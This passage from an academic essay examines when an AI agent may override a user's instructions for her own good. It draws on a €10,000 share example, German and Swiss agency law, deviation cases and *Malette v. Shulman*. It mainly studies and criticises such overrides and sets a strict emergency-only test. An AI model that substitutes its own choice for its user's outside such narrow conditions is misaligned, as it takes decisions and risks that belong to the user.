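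In the €10,000 case, the user has an even chance of losing a fifth of her money, and the loss would fall on her alone. A loyal agent would make sure she knew this, ask whether she could afford to lose €2,000, and disclose any commission it earns on either option. It might also advise against the share. Erickson's examples all involve warning, disclosing or refusing, and he describes the fiduciary as an adviser and not a moral authority. Human fiduciaries work within similar limits. A surgeon who thinks her patient has chosen the wrong operation can decline to perform it, but she can't perform a different one without his consent.

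### Better knowledge of the odds

The agent may also know something about the odds that the user doesn't. Suppose she asks for the share because she thinks it has an even chance of paying €14,000, but the agent has good evidence that the chance is only 30 per cent. A user with r(p) = p would value the share at 8,000 + 0.3 × 6,000 = €9,800, which is less than the safe option. She would prefer the safe option if the chance were below about 38 per cent, and a slightly more cautious user with r(p) = p^1.2 would prefer it if the chance were below about 45 per cent.

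The same argument can support a bold override. A user with r(p) = p² prefers the safe option at even odds but would prefer the share if its chance of success were above 62 per cent.

This is the best argument for substitution so far, because the agent accepts the user's attitude to risk and corrects only a number. But the agent can usually tell her the number in one sentence, which leaves her free to question the evidence. It may also need her answer, because it could know the odds exactly and still not know which option she would want. For example, if the true chance is 40 per cent, a user with r(p) = p should keep the share and a user with r(p) = p^1.2 should drop it.

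Each of these protective duties gives the agent a reason to speak up, and some give it a reason to refuse. They support substituting the agent's choice for the user's only when speaking up would come too late and refusing would leave the user in danger.

### When German law allows a departure from instructions

Under the German Civil Code's *Title 12. Mandate, contract for the management of the affairs of another*, a mandate is an agreement to carry out a transaction for someone else without pay. Section 665 allows the person carrying it out to depart from instructions if he may assume that the person who gave them would approve if she knew the facts. He must notify her first and wait for her decision, unless the delay would be dangerous. Section 675 generally extends this rule to paid managers. Like American agency law, these rules apply to an AI agent only by analogy.

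The rule lets the agent imagine that the user knows more than she does but, on the natural reading, not that she has different aims or less appetite for risk. If the agent learns that the company whose shares she chose has been faking its accounts, it can assume that most users would want to know and would change their minds. Believing that shares are unsuitable for her doesn't give it a reason to assume that she would change hers.

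Even if his assumption is well founded, he still has to ask her, and in a way that leaves her room to decide. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that developers may be tempted to avoid liability by having users approve an agent's plans at the last second. They think approval is genuine only if the user has adequate access to the details and enough attention to consider them.

Section 665 makes an exception for dangerous delay but doesn't define the danger. Share prices move constantly, so waiting for an answer might always cost the user money. If any possible loss were enough, no trading agent would ever have to ask, so the exception makes sense only for serious losses.

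The Swiss *Code of Obligations* (1911) is stricter about contacting the other person first. Someone acting for another person may depart from her instructions only to the extent that circumstances prevent him from getting her permission, and only if he can safely assume she would have given it. Under this rule, an AI agent may not depart from a user's instructions on its own if she can answer a message.

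In Germany, as in the United States, someone who simply disagrees with his instructions can stop acting. Section 671 of the Civil Code lets him end the mandate at any time, but he must normally leave the other person able to make different arrangements.

The German Civil Code's *Title 13. Agency without specific authorisation* covers people who act for someone else without instructions. They must manage the matter as that person's interests require, in view of her real or presumed will. If they step in against her will and should have realised it, they must compensate her for the resulting damage, even if they meant well and were not otherwise at fault.

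### A test for permissible overrides

London and Heidari draw similar conditions from moral philosophy. Paternalism towards a competent adult is justified only if the person interfering knows what the adult would choose on her own considered values. The adult must be unaware of some fact that would lead her to choose it, and there must be no way to inform her in the circumstances. The interference must also not burden her more than the risk it averts. The friend on the subway platform meets these conditions, but he would not if he stopped the whole train or injured the man.

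An AI agent should face a stricter test than the friend, because the friend can see which train it is and knows where the man is going. London and Heidari expect that estimates of another person's values will often be wrong, and they warn against treating their conditions as a case for building paternalistic systems. Because an agent's estimates are likely to be unreliable, an override should at least prevent something serious.

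The arithmetic of the €10,000 case shows why. Suppose an override leaves the user better off by G when the agent is right about her and worse off by C when it is wrong. It benefits her on average only if the chance that the agent is right exceeds C / (C + G). Preventing a more serious loss makes G larger, so the agent can be less certain. A milder intervention makes C smaller, which also lowers the certainty needed.

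An agent may therefore substitute a different action only if all of these conditions hold when it acts:

- It has specific evidence that the user lacks an important fact or is temporarily unable to decide, and it knows what she would choose otherwise.
- The action she asked for threatens her with a grave and irreversible loss.
- There is no time to tell her and get an answer.
- No less intrusive response would prevent the loss, and the substitute does no more than is needed.

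Milder responses need less justification. An agent can warn the user whenever it has something useful to add, and ask again if it has real doubts. It can also decline an order it considers reckless, as a financial adviser can, if it says so in time for the user to go elsewhere.

Here is how the test applies to three requests.

| Condition | Retirement fund into lottery tickets | €10,000 into the share | Driving faster |
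|---|---|---|---|
| Missing facts or capacity | Possible | No sign of it | Only at moments of distraction |
| Grave and irreversible loss | Yes | Normally no | Possible |
| No time to ask | No | No | Only in an emergency |
| Least intrusive response | Hold the order and ask, then perhaps refuse | Warn and buy | Warn, or brake briefly in an emergency |

#### The retirement fund

Suppose a user tells her agent to spend her entire €200,000 retirement fund on lottery tickets. She may be the victim of a scam or in a mental health crisis, or she may know exactly what she is doing. The agent can hold the order for a day and ask whether she means it. If the delay costs her the equivalent of €20 when she does and saves her nearly €200,000 when she doesn't, the delay is worthwhile even if the chance that she doesn't mean it is only about 1 in 10,000.

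If she calmly confirms, soft paternalism gives the agent no further reason to stop her. A hard paternalist would still refuse, and so might a firm that doesn't want to help her ruin herself. But neither has a reason to move the money into a bond fund. Refusing already keeps the €200,000 out of the lottery, so moving it prevents no further loss and makes another decision that belongs to her.

#### The share

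The share case fails the test early because the user understands the bet, can probably recover from losing €2,000, and is there to answer questions. If she needed the €10,000 for an operation next month, the loss could be grave, but the agent could still ask her about it. A bold override also fails the test. A user who gets €10,300 when she might have had €14,000 has missed a gain, and that is not an emergency that justifies acting without her.

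#### An override that passes

A substitution is usually justified only if doing nothing would also be dangerous. Suppose a user tells her agent to renew her home insurance with a particular company just before the old policy runs out at midnight, and then boards a long flight. An hour before the deadline, the company collapses. The agent can't reach her, and her house will be uninsured if the agent waits, so it buys a one-month policy from another insurer and sends her a message explaining why. The agent has changed the insurer but kept her aim and left the long-term choice to her, whereas buying a five-year policy would have gone too far.

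She could also have agreed to such a step beforehand. London and Heidari describe people who install software to stop themselves sending messages while drunk, or who might have an AI system block likely scams. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to align their immediate actions with their deeper goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines or enforces those goals. An agent that enforces a rule against late-night gambling has the user's prior agreement if she set the rule, but not if the developer assumed she would want it.

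#### The driver's speed

Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a passenger who hates being late and whose autonomous car calculates that its best chance of arriving on time is to drive 30 miles per hour over the limit. To see how much of the objection to driving that fast is paternalistic, suppose first that she is alone on a private track and has asked for that speed. She knows a crash could kill her, and the car can ask her about her choice, so it has no case for choosing a different speed. It could still refuse to exceed a limit she knew about in advance.

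By contrast, London and Heidari count automatic braking as a possible case of justified paternalism when the driver is distracted. She hasn't seen the obstacle, there is no time to explain, and the car returns control within seconds. The car would not be justified in keeping her at a low speed for the rest of the journey.

A request to go slowly can raise the same issue. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that traffic in Chicago sometimes moves at 20 miles per hour over the limit, and driving much slower than the surrounding cars is dangerous. A passenger who asks for a low speed because she thinks it is always safer may be mistaken. The car should tell her about the danger, since she might rather take another route than drive faster.

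On a public road, the main reason to limit her speed is that she could kill somebody else. That reason isn't paternalistic, and it doesn't depend on what she knows or whether there is time to ask her, because she can accept risks only for herself. A car that slows down to protect other people doesn't have to pass this test. In the €10,000 case, nobody else stands to lose, so the agent can't defend its override in the same way.

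## When the result is bad: how much of it the agent answers for

The first claim of full ownership is that the overriding side answers for the whole loss. English and American judges long ago had to decide which losses belong to someone who replaces an agreed plan with his own, as when carriers took goods by the wrong route or warehouse keepers stored them in the wrong building. An override raises the same problem, but the rulings are only analogies for AI, because they concern people who had made contracts and because they settle who pays rather than who is to blame.

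### Would the loss have happened anyway?

In *Davis v Garrett* (1830), a carrier agreed to take lime by barge from the River Medway to the Regent's Canal in London. According to Hubbard's *Deviation in contracts of sea carriage* (1986), the master first called at two ports in the opposite direction for no apparent reason, which delayed the barge by 24 hours. A storm then caught it, the lime got wet, and fire destroyed the barge. The contract excused the carrier from losses due to fire and the dangers of the sea. The carrier also argued that the loss was too remote from the detour or, as a Missouri court summarised the argument in *Collier v. Valentine*, that the same thing might have happened without the detour.

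Chief Justice Tindal rejected the argument. He held that a wrongdoer may not "apportion or qualify his own wrong", so the carrier could not rely on the mere possibility that the loss would also have happened on the proper route. If that were enough, carriers would hardly ever have to pay, since a storm can strike anywhere. Tindal added that the answer might be different if the carrier could show that the same loss must have happened anyway.

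For an override, this means the user has to show a loss that came from the agent's choice. The overriding side then has to prove that the user would have lost the money anyway. If a bold override ends at €8,000, the overriding side can't split the €2,300 loss between its own decision and the fall in the share price.

Other baselines are harder to establish. Suppose a user asks her agent to send an investor a bold pitch, but the agent sends a modest one and the investor says no. Nobody knows whether the bold pitch would have worked, so the user can't simply claim the investment she hoped for. But the overriding side can't escape blame by saying that the investor might have refused the bold pitch too. A judge could instead value the chance she lost. If the bold pitch had a 20 per cent chance of bringing in €50,000 of profit, and the modest one had none, the override cost her €10,000 on average.

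### Does the loss match what was wrong with the override?

The baseline shows how much worse off the user is, but some of that loss may have little to do with why the override was wrong. In *Lilley v Doubleday* (1881), a warehouse keeper agreed to store goods in one place but put them in another, where they burned. He had to pay even though the loss was not due to his negligence. *Lunn v. Lepper* (1935), a New Jersey case about burned furniture, quotes Judge Grove's reasoning in *Lilley* that someone who deals with entrusted property in an unauthorised way "takes upon himself the risk of so doing". Grove allowed exceptions if the goods would inevitably have been destroyed in either place or if the risk was inherent in the goods themselves.

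The judge in *Lunn* says the rule applies even if the new building is just as safe as the old one. In support, he cites a treatise on torts (wrongs for which a person can sue) that discusses someone who hires a horse for one journey and takes it on another. The treatise says it doesn't matter whether the change harmed the owner, because "even a more beneficial contract cannot be substituted for another" unless both sides agree. A user could make a similar objection to an override meant for her own good.

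A rival principle limits responsibility to the kind of harm that made the act wrong. Suppose a user with a mild nut allergy asks for a plain cake, and the agent orders a nut cake from a different bakery because it has decided that small doses will cure her. If she has a reaction, the overriding side should answer for it, because the danger of a reaction was the reason not to make the swap. If the courier knocks over her vase, the swap helped cause the damage, since a different courier would have brought the plain cake. But the danger to her vase was not a reason against the swap, and it seems unfair to hold the overriding side responsible for a coincidence.

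*Mortimer v Otto*, a New York case that *Lunn v. Lepper* also quotes, shows that the two approaches often lead to the same result. The warehouse keepers blamed the fire rather than their choice of room. The court answered that fire is an ordinary danger, and that the parties had safety from fire in mind when they agreed on a particular room. A fire in the wrong room was therefore the kind of harm the agreement was meant to prevent.

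The same reasoning applies to the ordinary results in the €10,000 case. A user who asks for the safe option wants to avoid ending up with €8,000, and a user who asks for the share wants the chance of €14,000. If the agent buys the share for the first user and it falls, or chooses the safe option for the second and the share rises, the user suffers the kind of loss that made the override wrong. Whoever overrode the first user can't call the fall in the share price an outside event, because they accepted that risk when they bought the share.

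The approaches differ when something happens that nobody had in mind, such as the failure of an apparently sound bank. A defender of Grove's rule would say that the wrong in an override is taking the choice away from the user, so whoever chose the substitute bears all its risks. A defender of the narrower principle would reply that this makes the agent an insurer against everything that happens afterwards.

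When the bank fails, somebody has to bear the loss, and it is fairer to put it on the side that picked the bank than on a user who had asked for something else. That is a good reason to hold that side liable, but not to blame anyone for the collapse, which nobody could have foreseen, however careful they were. Grove's rule is therefore a reasonable guide to what the overriding side should pay after an override it had no right to make, while the narrower principle is a better guide to what it is to blame for.

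#### Limits in the small print

Shipping law once went further than Grove. In *Joseph Thorley v Orchis* (1907), a ship sailing from Limassol to London stopped at two extra ports in Asia Minor, and its cargo was damaged during unloading in London. The detour hadn't caused the damage, and the contract excused the carrier from damage of that kind. The court still held that the carrier had lost the contract's protection, because keeping to the route was a condition of that protection.

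By analogy with the shipping cases, a firm whose agent overrides a user might lose the benefit of any limit on damages in its terms of service, but the analogy is shaky. Hubbard describes how English judges extended the shipping cases into a rule that a sufficiently serious breach of any contract defeated such limits, and how the House of Lords rejected that rule in 1980. In ordinary contracts, whether a limit survives a breach depends on how a court reads the limit. Lord Wilberforce thought it might be best to treat the shipping cases as a special body of law with its own historical and commercial reasons.

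### Liability for chance and leniency in an emergency

German law's rules on acting for someone without instructions distinguish meddling from rescue, so they treat the same unlucky result differently depending on why someone stepped in. That makes them useful here, though they fit an AI agent that overrides a user only loosely, because the agent isn't a person and it has instructions that it disregards.

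Under section 678 of the German Civil Code (Federal Ministry of Justice translation), someone who should have known he was acting against another person's will must pay for the damage. According to a model exam answer from the University of Göttingen, the fault lies in taking the matter on at all. Course notes from Ruhr University Bochum, *Geschäftsführung ohne Auftrag (GoA)*, call this liability for chance and extend it to all "adequately" caused loss, a term that roughly excludes losses that arise only through a freakish chain of events.

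If a user has clearly asked for the safe option, an agent that buys the share knows it is acting against her will. By analogy with section 678, the agent's side would owe her the €2,300 even if the agent chose the share with great care and the price fell for reasons nobody could have predicted.

Under section 680, someone trying to ward off imminent danger is liable only for harm they cause intentionally or through gross negligence, meaning serious carelessness. Weber (2022), in *Der unterschätzte § 680 BGB in der Klausurbearbeitung*, an article for law students, gives the example of a woman who pulls a drowning man out of the Danube and carelessly tears his expensive pullover. She owes him nothing for the pullover. The rule is meant to encourage people to help and to allow for the fact that someone who has to act fast can't check everything and is more likely to make mistakes.

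The danger can be to money as well as to life, but Weber lists several limits. The harm must be about to happen, and the danger must be substantial compared with the damage a rescue might do. The rescuer must not have caused the danger and must be acting to avert it. A failed rescue gets the same leniency as a successful one.

An even chance of losing €2,000 on a share doesn't meet these conditions, because the user isn't in imminent danger and has chosen to take the risk. The agent that bought a one-month insurance policy an hour before its user's house became uninsured comes much closer to meeting them. If the new insurer also collapsed a week later, without warning, the agent's side would owe nothing under a rule like section 680.

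#### False alarms

The law is less clear when the danger turns out not to exist. Suppose the woman at the Danube reasonably but wrongly thinks the man is drowning. Weber reports that the courts and probably most legal scholars would still apply section 680, although Germany's highest civil court hasn't decided the point. Opponents argue that a man in no danger gains nothing from a rescue and shouldn't have to bear the damage. Those who favour leniency disagree about whether a slightly careless mistake about the danger should count against the rescuer. Weber would count only a grossly careless one, since people who stop to make sure may arrive too late.

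This argument is weaker for an AI agent. A passer-by meets one emergency and has seconds to judge it, but a firm can test its agent on thousands of past cases before releasing it. If the firm knows that 19 of every 20 alarms will be false, it can't excuse each one as a mistake made under pressure. Its agent may also need only a moment to run checks that would take a person an hour. A court or regulator that borrowed section 680 for AI would have good reason to ask how the alarm performs across all users, and not only whether a particular alarm looked reasonable at the time.

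Under one article of the Swiss Code of Obligations, a person who acts for someone else is liable for negligence, but a judge should be more lenient if he was trying to avert imminent damage. If he acts against the other person's express or otherwise recognisable will, he is also liable for chance events, unless he proves that they would have occurred without him. This is Tindal's exception with an explicit burden of proof. The strict rule doesn't apply if the other person's prohibition was immoral or illegal.

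The Swiss article doesn't specify which rule prevails when an agent acts against an explicit "no" to avert an imminent danger. In German law, as the University of Göttingen answer applies it, section 680 also softens the test for whether someone should have known that his help was unwelcome. That helps a rescuer who misjudges what a stranger would want, but it is little help to an agent that knows the user refused, because the agent hasn't misjudged what the user wants.

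### What remains with the user

Full ownership also means that the user shares no responsibility for the result. That is usually right, because the agent replaced the option she chose. But she can contribute to a bad result by misleading the agent, keeping the substitute once she knows about it, or perhaps choosing an agent she knew might override her.

#### False information

Suppose a user tells the agent to buy the share and adds, as a joke, that a stranger is standing over her and forcing her to do it. The agent believes her, can't reach anyone else, and puts the €10,000 into the safe option instead. The share then pays €14,000. She is €3,700 below the baseline, and her joke is a large part of the reason.

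German lawyers have considered a similar case, in which someone is at fault for making a situation look dangerous and a rescuer steps in. Weber writes that even those who deny leniency to rescuers in false alarms would reduce that person's claim for damages because of that fault. Those who allow leniency would also let the rescuer claim for his own losses.

The user shares responsibility for the result only if her false information affected what the agent did. If the agent replaces every order for a single share, the joke changed nothing and she bears no responsibility. A user who types the wrong income into a long form may have helped to cause the override, but she deserves little blame unless she was careless.

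#### Letting the change stand

A user who discovers an override and keeps the substitute has made her own choice. In *Hain v Tate & Lyle* (1936), another shipping case, Lord Atkin said that the wronged party may treat the contract as ended after a detour or keep it going. A party who knows its rights and keeps the contract going is bound by that decision, but has not necessarily forgiven the breach. Hubbard explains that the contract then remains in force, along with any limits on the carrier's liability.

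The German rule on ratification, or approval after the fact, has a bigger effect. According to notes by the law professor Lorenz, ratifying an unauthorised act has the same consequences as authorising it, including a duty to reimburse the expenses of the person who acted. If a user writes "fine, keep it", the agent's side can answer a later complaint much better than if the user had said nothing.

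If the user neither approves nor objects when she learns what the agent did, the loss can be divided into the part from before she found out and the part from after. Suppose the agent buys the share against her request for the safe option and tells her the next day, when the holding is worth €9,900. She can still sell without a fee and put the money into the safe option at the same 3 per cent, which would give her about €10,200. She decides to wait, and the share ends at €8,000, which is €2,300 less than she would have had if the agent had followed her request. About €100 of that loss was already unavoidable when she found out. The other €2,200 came from a risk she knowingly kept.

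This division is fair only if she understood what had happened and had a real chance to reverse it. In Yang's experiment, most people sent a letter that the assistant had silently changed, although they could read every word. A line in an account statement is therefore poor evidence that a user accepted the change. She should also have reasonable time to decide, particularly if the agent has put her into a kind of investment she has never owned and doesn't know how to sell. Even if she bears most of the later loss, the original override was still just as wrong.

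#### Choosing an agent known to override

Firms might try to settle this beforehand with a term letting the agent "adjust orders in the user's interest". Shipowners tried something similar with the "liberty clauses" Hubbard describes, which were meant to let a ship's master follow whatever course seemed convenient. The courts read these clauses narrowly and resolved doubts against the party that relied on them. A court that took the same approach to AI would be reluctant to read a vague power to adjust orders as permission to replace a share with a deposit.

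If a user knows that her agent always replaces single shares with a fund, and she chose it for that reason, she has agreed to the replacement and the agent hasn't overridden her. The case is harder if she has only read that the agent sometimes changes orders. Knowing that something may happen isn't the same as agreeing to it, just as a diner who has heard that a restaurant muddles its orders can still send back the wrong dish. The user's knowledge counts for more if she could easily have picked an agent that follows instructions, and for very little if every agent on offer behaves the same way.

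Holding the agent fully responsible for a bad result is therefore a sensible starting point when the user gave accurate information and learned of the change too late to reverse it, but it is too strong as a general rule.

### Is bad luck an excuse?

Many people would judge the agent's side more harshly if a bold override ended at €8,000 than if the same override ended at €14,000. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Luck*, Nelkin (2025) traces the debate about such judgements to a pair of articles by Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel. Williams said he had expected the phrase "moral luck" to suggest a contradiction in terms.

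The contradiction comes from the control principle, which holds that people are morally responsible only for what they can control. Nagel defines moral luck as occurring when a significant aspect of what someone does depends on factors beyond his control and we still judge him morally in that respect (quoted in the chapter *Responsibility and Moral Luck* of the textbook *Introduction to Ethics*). Besides luck in results, Nagel discusses luck in a person's circumstances and in the kind of person he is.

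Williams explored the problem with a story loosely based on the painter Paul Gauguin. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* describes his Gauguin as reasonably happy with his family and feeling some responsibility towards them, but abandoning them to paint. Williams argues that whether this choice was rationally justified depends partly on luck, because it depends on how the painting turns out. He concludes that either moral value is sometimes a matter of luck or it isn't the supreme kind of value.

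Williams's argument doesn't apply directly to overrides, so it doesn't rule out judging one before the result is known. He begins with rational justification, and a choice can turn out to be unjustified in that sense without becoming a worse wrong to somebody else. After a loss, a firm may conclude that its policy of bold overrides was foolish, but the user's complaint that the agent had no right to make the choice was already sound when the agent placed the order.

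#### More to answer for, but the same degree of blame

Michael Zimmerman's reply keeps much of the control principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains it with two would-be murderers, only one of whom succeeds. He alone is responsible for a death, so luck has affected what he is responsible for, but the two may still be blameworthy to the same degree.

This applies to two identical bold overrides, the first ending at €14,000 and the second at €8,000. In both cases, the side that overrode the user is to blame for replacing her choice. The second side is also to blame for a loss of €2,300, so it has more to apologise for and repair, but it didn't behave any worse than the first. It can therefore answer "We were unlucky" if accused of behaving worse because the money was lost, but bad luck doesn't excuse overriding her.

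Hartman's *In Defense of Moral Luck* takes the opposing view that luck in results can affect how blameworthy someone is. This fits the common reaction that, of two equally reckless drivers, the one who kills a pedestrian is more to blame. Someone who shares that reaction may think Zimmerman's account gives too little weight to the death. It may also be odd that someone can be to blame for more things without being more to blame.

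Zimmerman's reply is the more convincing one in the €10,000 case. In everyday life, a bad result is often evidence of carelessness, which can make it reasonable to think worse of a driver who hits a pedestrian until we know more. Here the odds were public and the two agents did the same thing, so we learn nothing new about how either of them acted from the fall in the price. The second side has a loss to put right, which can explain the remaining feeling that it did worse. The answer is less clear when an override ends in a death, because calling the difference a matter of repair sounds too mild.

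#### When luck averages out

A firm whose agent overrides many users can blame much less of the result on luck. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 bold overrides, all at even odds and with independent results. Almost certainly, between 450 and 550 users will lose €2,300 each, and the expected total loss is €1.15 million. The firm can't know which users will lose, but it knows that hundreds will. It chose the policy that produces these losses, which are about as predictable as its other business costs.

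#### Paying for the loss or for the exposure

If luck doesn't change the degree of blame, perhaps the overriding side should pay the same amount whatever happens. It could compensate every user for being exposed to the gamble. For the user with r(p) = p², that exposure costs €800 by her own reckoning. Paying €2,300 after every loss and nothing after a gain costs the overriding side €1,150 per override on average, so it could complain that it is paying too much.

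But compensation is meant to put the user where she would have been. A payment of €800 leaves the unlucky user €1,500 short of the baseline, and gives the lucky one €800 on top of a gain of €3,700. The €800 figure also depends on r(0.5), which is very hard to measure for a real person, while anyone can look up what the share and the safe option paid. The size of the payment can consistently follow the result while the degree of blame stays the same, because the payment is for what she lost, while blame depends on how the overriding side behaved.

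### Four bad results

The table applies these distinctions to four results. An override is "permitted" if it met the conditions for permissibility when the agent acted. The €10,000 case doesn't meet them, so the last column uses different facts. For a cautious override, suppose the money is all the user has, the firm holding it will collapse tonight, and news has just broken that the company whose shares she ordered faked its accounts. She is on a flight, so the agent moves the money to a bank. A permitted bold override is harder to imagine, since holding cash would nearly always be enough.

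In every row, the user gave accurate information and learned of the change too late to reverse it.

| Result | Below the baseline | Not permitted: blame | Not permitted: liability | Permitted: blame and liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold override ends at €8,000 | €2,300 | For the override and the loss | €2,300 | No blame; no liability without gross carelessness |
| Cautious override, and the share pays €14,000 | €3,700 | For the override and the missed gain | €3,700 | The same |
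| Cautious override, and the bank fails, leaving €6,000 | €2,000 or €8,000, depending on the share | For the override and any missed gain, but not for the bank's failure | €2,000 or €8,000 on Grove's rule; nothing or €3,700 on the narrower principle | The same |
| Bold override ends at €8,000, but the user's own choice would have left €7,000 | Nothing | For the override only | Nothing | The same |

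The first result is the easiest to judge. The user asked for the safe option to avoid this loss, which wouldn't have happened if the agent had complied, and the agent's side knowingly took the risk. The agent's side therefore answers for the whole loss, as under full ownership, but it is no more to blame than it would have been after a gain.

Measured against the baseline, the cautious override has the same structure. The user asked for the chance of €14,000, the agent took it away, and the share paid out. The missed gain is as clearly a result of the override as a loss would be, though whether it deserves as much blame is a separate question.

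Suppose that the bank failed although the agent had every reason to think it sound, and that no deposit insurance covers the money. If the share paid €14,000, the user is €8,000 below the baseline. She would have been €3,700 below it even if the bank had survived, and the failure cost her the other €4,300. On the narrower principle, the overriding side owes her only the €3,700. If the share paid €8,000, she is €2,000 below the baseline, but she would have been €2,300 above it if the bank had survived, so on the narrower principle the overriding side owes her nothing.

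Grove's rule gives the user the full €8,000 or €2,000. It is the better rule when the override was not permitted, because she never agreed to rely on this bank. Section 678 would probably give the same result, unless a court thought the failure so freakish that the override had not adequately caused the loss. The user's reasons can also change the answer under the narrower principle. If she asked for the share because she distrusts banks, a bank failure is the harm she wanted to avoid, and the reasoning in *Mortimer v Otto* would make the overriding side responsible for the whole loss.

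In the last variant, the user asked for the safe option, the agent bought the share, and the bank that offered the safe option then failed. She lost €2,000 of her original money, but following her request would have cost her €3,000. Tindal and Grove both left open an exception for this situation. Whoever overrode the request has to prove that the exception applies, for example by showing that the bank paid its depositors 70 cents in the euro and that she couldn't have withdrawn her money in time. A rumour that the bank was in trouble would not be enough.

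If the agent knew nothing of the bank's problems, the override was still wrong because it replaced her choice without a good reason. If it did know, her complaint is instead that it should have warned her, or kept the money in cash if it couldn't reach her. She would then have had €10,000. The agent therefore cost her €2,000 compared with a timely warning, though nothing compared with what she asked for.

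If an override was permitted, the overriding side did what it should have done on the evidence it had, so in all four variants a bad result is no reason to blame it. A rule like section 680 would also free it from liability unless it was grossly careless. That is reasonable because the user stands to benefit from such rescues, and a firm that had to pay for every unlucky one might build an agent that does nothing in an emergency. But the permission covers only what the emergency requires. Section 681 of the German Civil Code, in the Federal Ministry of Justice's translation, requires the rescuer to notify the other person as soon as appropriate and to wait for her decision if waiting is safe. If the agent moves the money to a bank during the user's flight and then doesn't tell her for a month, its side should be responsible for what she loses because she didn't know.

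## When the result is good: whether it excuses the override

Suppose the user asked for the safe option, but the agent bought the share and it paid €14,000, leaving her €3,700 above the baseline. The agent's side might claim that it owes her nothing, that it never wronged her, that nobody is to blame, or that it deserves praise. One of these claims can be true while the others are false. For example, someone who takes a stranger's coat by an honest mistake has infringed the stranger's rights without being to blame. Someone who borrows the coat without asking and returns it unharmed may owe the stranger only an apology.

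### The lucky adviser

Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine an adviser who gambles with a cautious client's retirement savings and, by luck, leaves her slightly richer. If her caution was only a means to money, there is nothing to compensate her for. If she also cared about keeping her savings out of such bets, the winnings may or may not make up for that loss, depending on their size. Suppose she would have given up €1,000 to avoid the bet. Winning €400 leaves her €600 worse off by her own reckoning, while winning €50,000 leaves her well ahead.

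The first view, that a risk attitude is only a strategy, can also give the adviser a defence. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that on this view we might prefer an assistant that doesn't share the user's attitude when that attitude rests on errors in reasoning. An investor who makes the safe choice every time will very probably retire with much less than one who accepts some risk. An adviser could therefore argue that his client's caution about each investment was defeating her wish for a comfortable retirement.

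That argument might support recommending a mixed portfolio, but it doesn't excuse an adviser who risked all of her retirement savings for a slight gain. If the safe investment would have left her with €206,000, and the bet paid either €207,000 or nothing, the bet was better on average only if its chance of winning was above 99.5 per cent. The win is weak evidence that the chance was that high, because a reckless bet at even odds also wins half the time.

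The client may have been wronged on either view, since she never gave informed consent to the bet. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that if autonomy matters for its own sake, we might always have a reason not to interfere with someone's plans without her consent, whatever role risk attitudes play in her life. Other considerations could outweigh that reason in an extreme case. But the adviser faced no emergency, and he took the decision away from her before the bet paid off.

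One could object that an act hardly wrongs someone if it leaves them better off. Courts have had to consider this argument from doctors who overrode their patients' choices.

### An operation on the other ear

In *Mohr v. Williams* (Minnesota, 1905), a woman consulted an ear specialist about her right ear. He found a perforated eardrum and a polyp, and she agreed to an operation. Once she was unconscious, he examined her left ear fully for the first time and found it in worse condition, with dead bone in the middle ear. The right ear was less serious than he had expected, so he operated on the left instead.

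The judges thought the evidence fairly showed that the operation was skilful and generally beneficial, although the patient claimed that it had greatly impaired her hearing. They held that it was still an assault and battery unless she had consented or there was an emergency, and that a jury had to decide both questions. In their view, a patient who agrees to an operation authorises the surgeon "to the extent of the consent given, but no further".

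The operation's benefit affected only the damages. The judges said that a jury setting the amount should consider the patient's illness, the benefit of the operation and the surgeon's good faith. The first jury awarded $14,322.50. The trial judge considered this excessive and ordered a new trial, and the higher court upheld his order. The second jury awarded $3,500, but the trial judge then ruled for the surgeon, apparently because he thought the evidence conclusively proved an emergency. In *Mohr v. Williams* (1906), the Minnesota Supreme Court reversed that ruling but let the surgeon apply for another trial.

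They also noticed that he had found an obstruction in the left ear nearly three weeks before the operation and had not investigated it. If the ear's condition was critical and he could have anticipated this, the delay was hard to explain. An AI agent that had three weeks to ask its user a question would likewise find it hard to justify a claim that there was no time to ask.

### A life saved against written instructions

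The result was much clearer in the Ontario Court of Appeal's *Malette v. Shulman* (1990). Georgette Malette arrived at a hospital unconscious and bleeding heavily after a car crash. A nurse found a signed card in her purse in which she identified herself as a Jehovah's Witness and refused blood under any circumstances. Dr David Shulman knew about the card, but he gave her transfusions when her condition worsened and refused to stop when her daughter objected. Malette made a very good recovery and sued him.

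The trial judge found that Shulman had treated her competently and carefully, and that the treatment may well have saved her life. He nevertheless awarded her $20,000 for battery, and the Ontario Court of Appeal upheld the award. Without the card, Shulman could lawfully have given her blood, because a doctor may assume that an unconscious patient would want emergency help unless the patient has refused it in advance.

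Shulman argued that the patient might have changed her religion, signed the card under family pressure, or changed her mind if he had been able to warn her that she was dying. The judges called these inferences speculative because nothing in the evidence supported them. He could have treated her if he had had real evidence that the card didn't express her wishes. An AI agent is in Shulman's position when it can only speculate that its user no longer means what she said, but an extra zero in her order would give it specific evidence.

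On damages, Shulman argued that the competent treatment, the favourable result and his good faith should reduce the award to a nominal sum. The court thought this argument had some force but left the award unchanged, because the trial judge had found that Malette suffered mentally and emotionally. Jehovah's Witnesses like Malette believe that accepting blood forfeits their chance of resurrection. The result was excellent by the doctor's standards but seriously harmful by hers, so anyone who says that an override turned out well should specify whose standards they are using.

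The trial judge also called Shulman "well-motivated throughout", which is a reason to blame him less than a careless or self-interested doctor. His motives and care would have been the same if Malette had died despite the transfusions, so this reason for blaming him less does not depend on her survival.

Shulman complained that the ruling left doctors open to lawsuits whatever they did, since a patient's family might sue if she died without blood. The court answered that a doctor who honours such a card breaches no duty, and that the patient is responsible for any harmful consequences. Similarly, if the agent in the €10,000 case warns the user about the share and then buys it as she asked, she is responsible for the loss if the price falls.

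Both cases concern people's bodies, which the law guards more strictly than their savings, and Malette's refusal expressed her deepest beliefs. The rulings show that judges can, without contradiction, find that someone was wronged even when the result was good, but they don't imply that every user should get $20,000 when an override turns out well. A user who cared only about money and ended up with €14,000 would have little to claim.

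### Wrongs without loss

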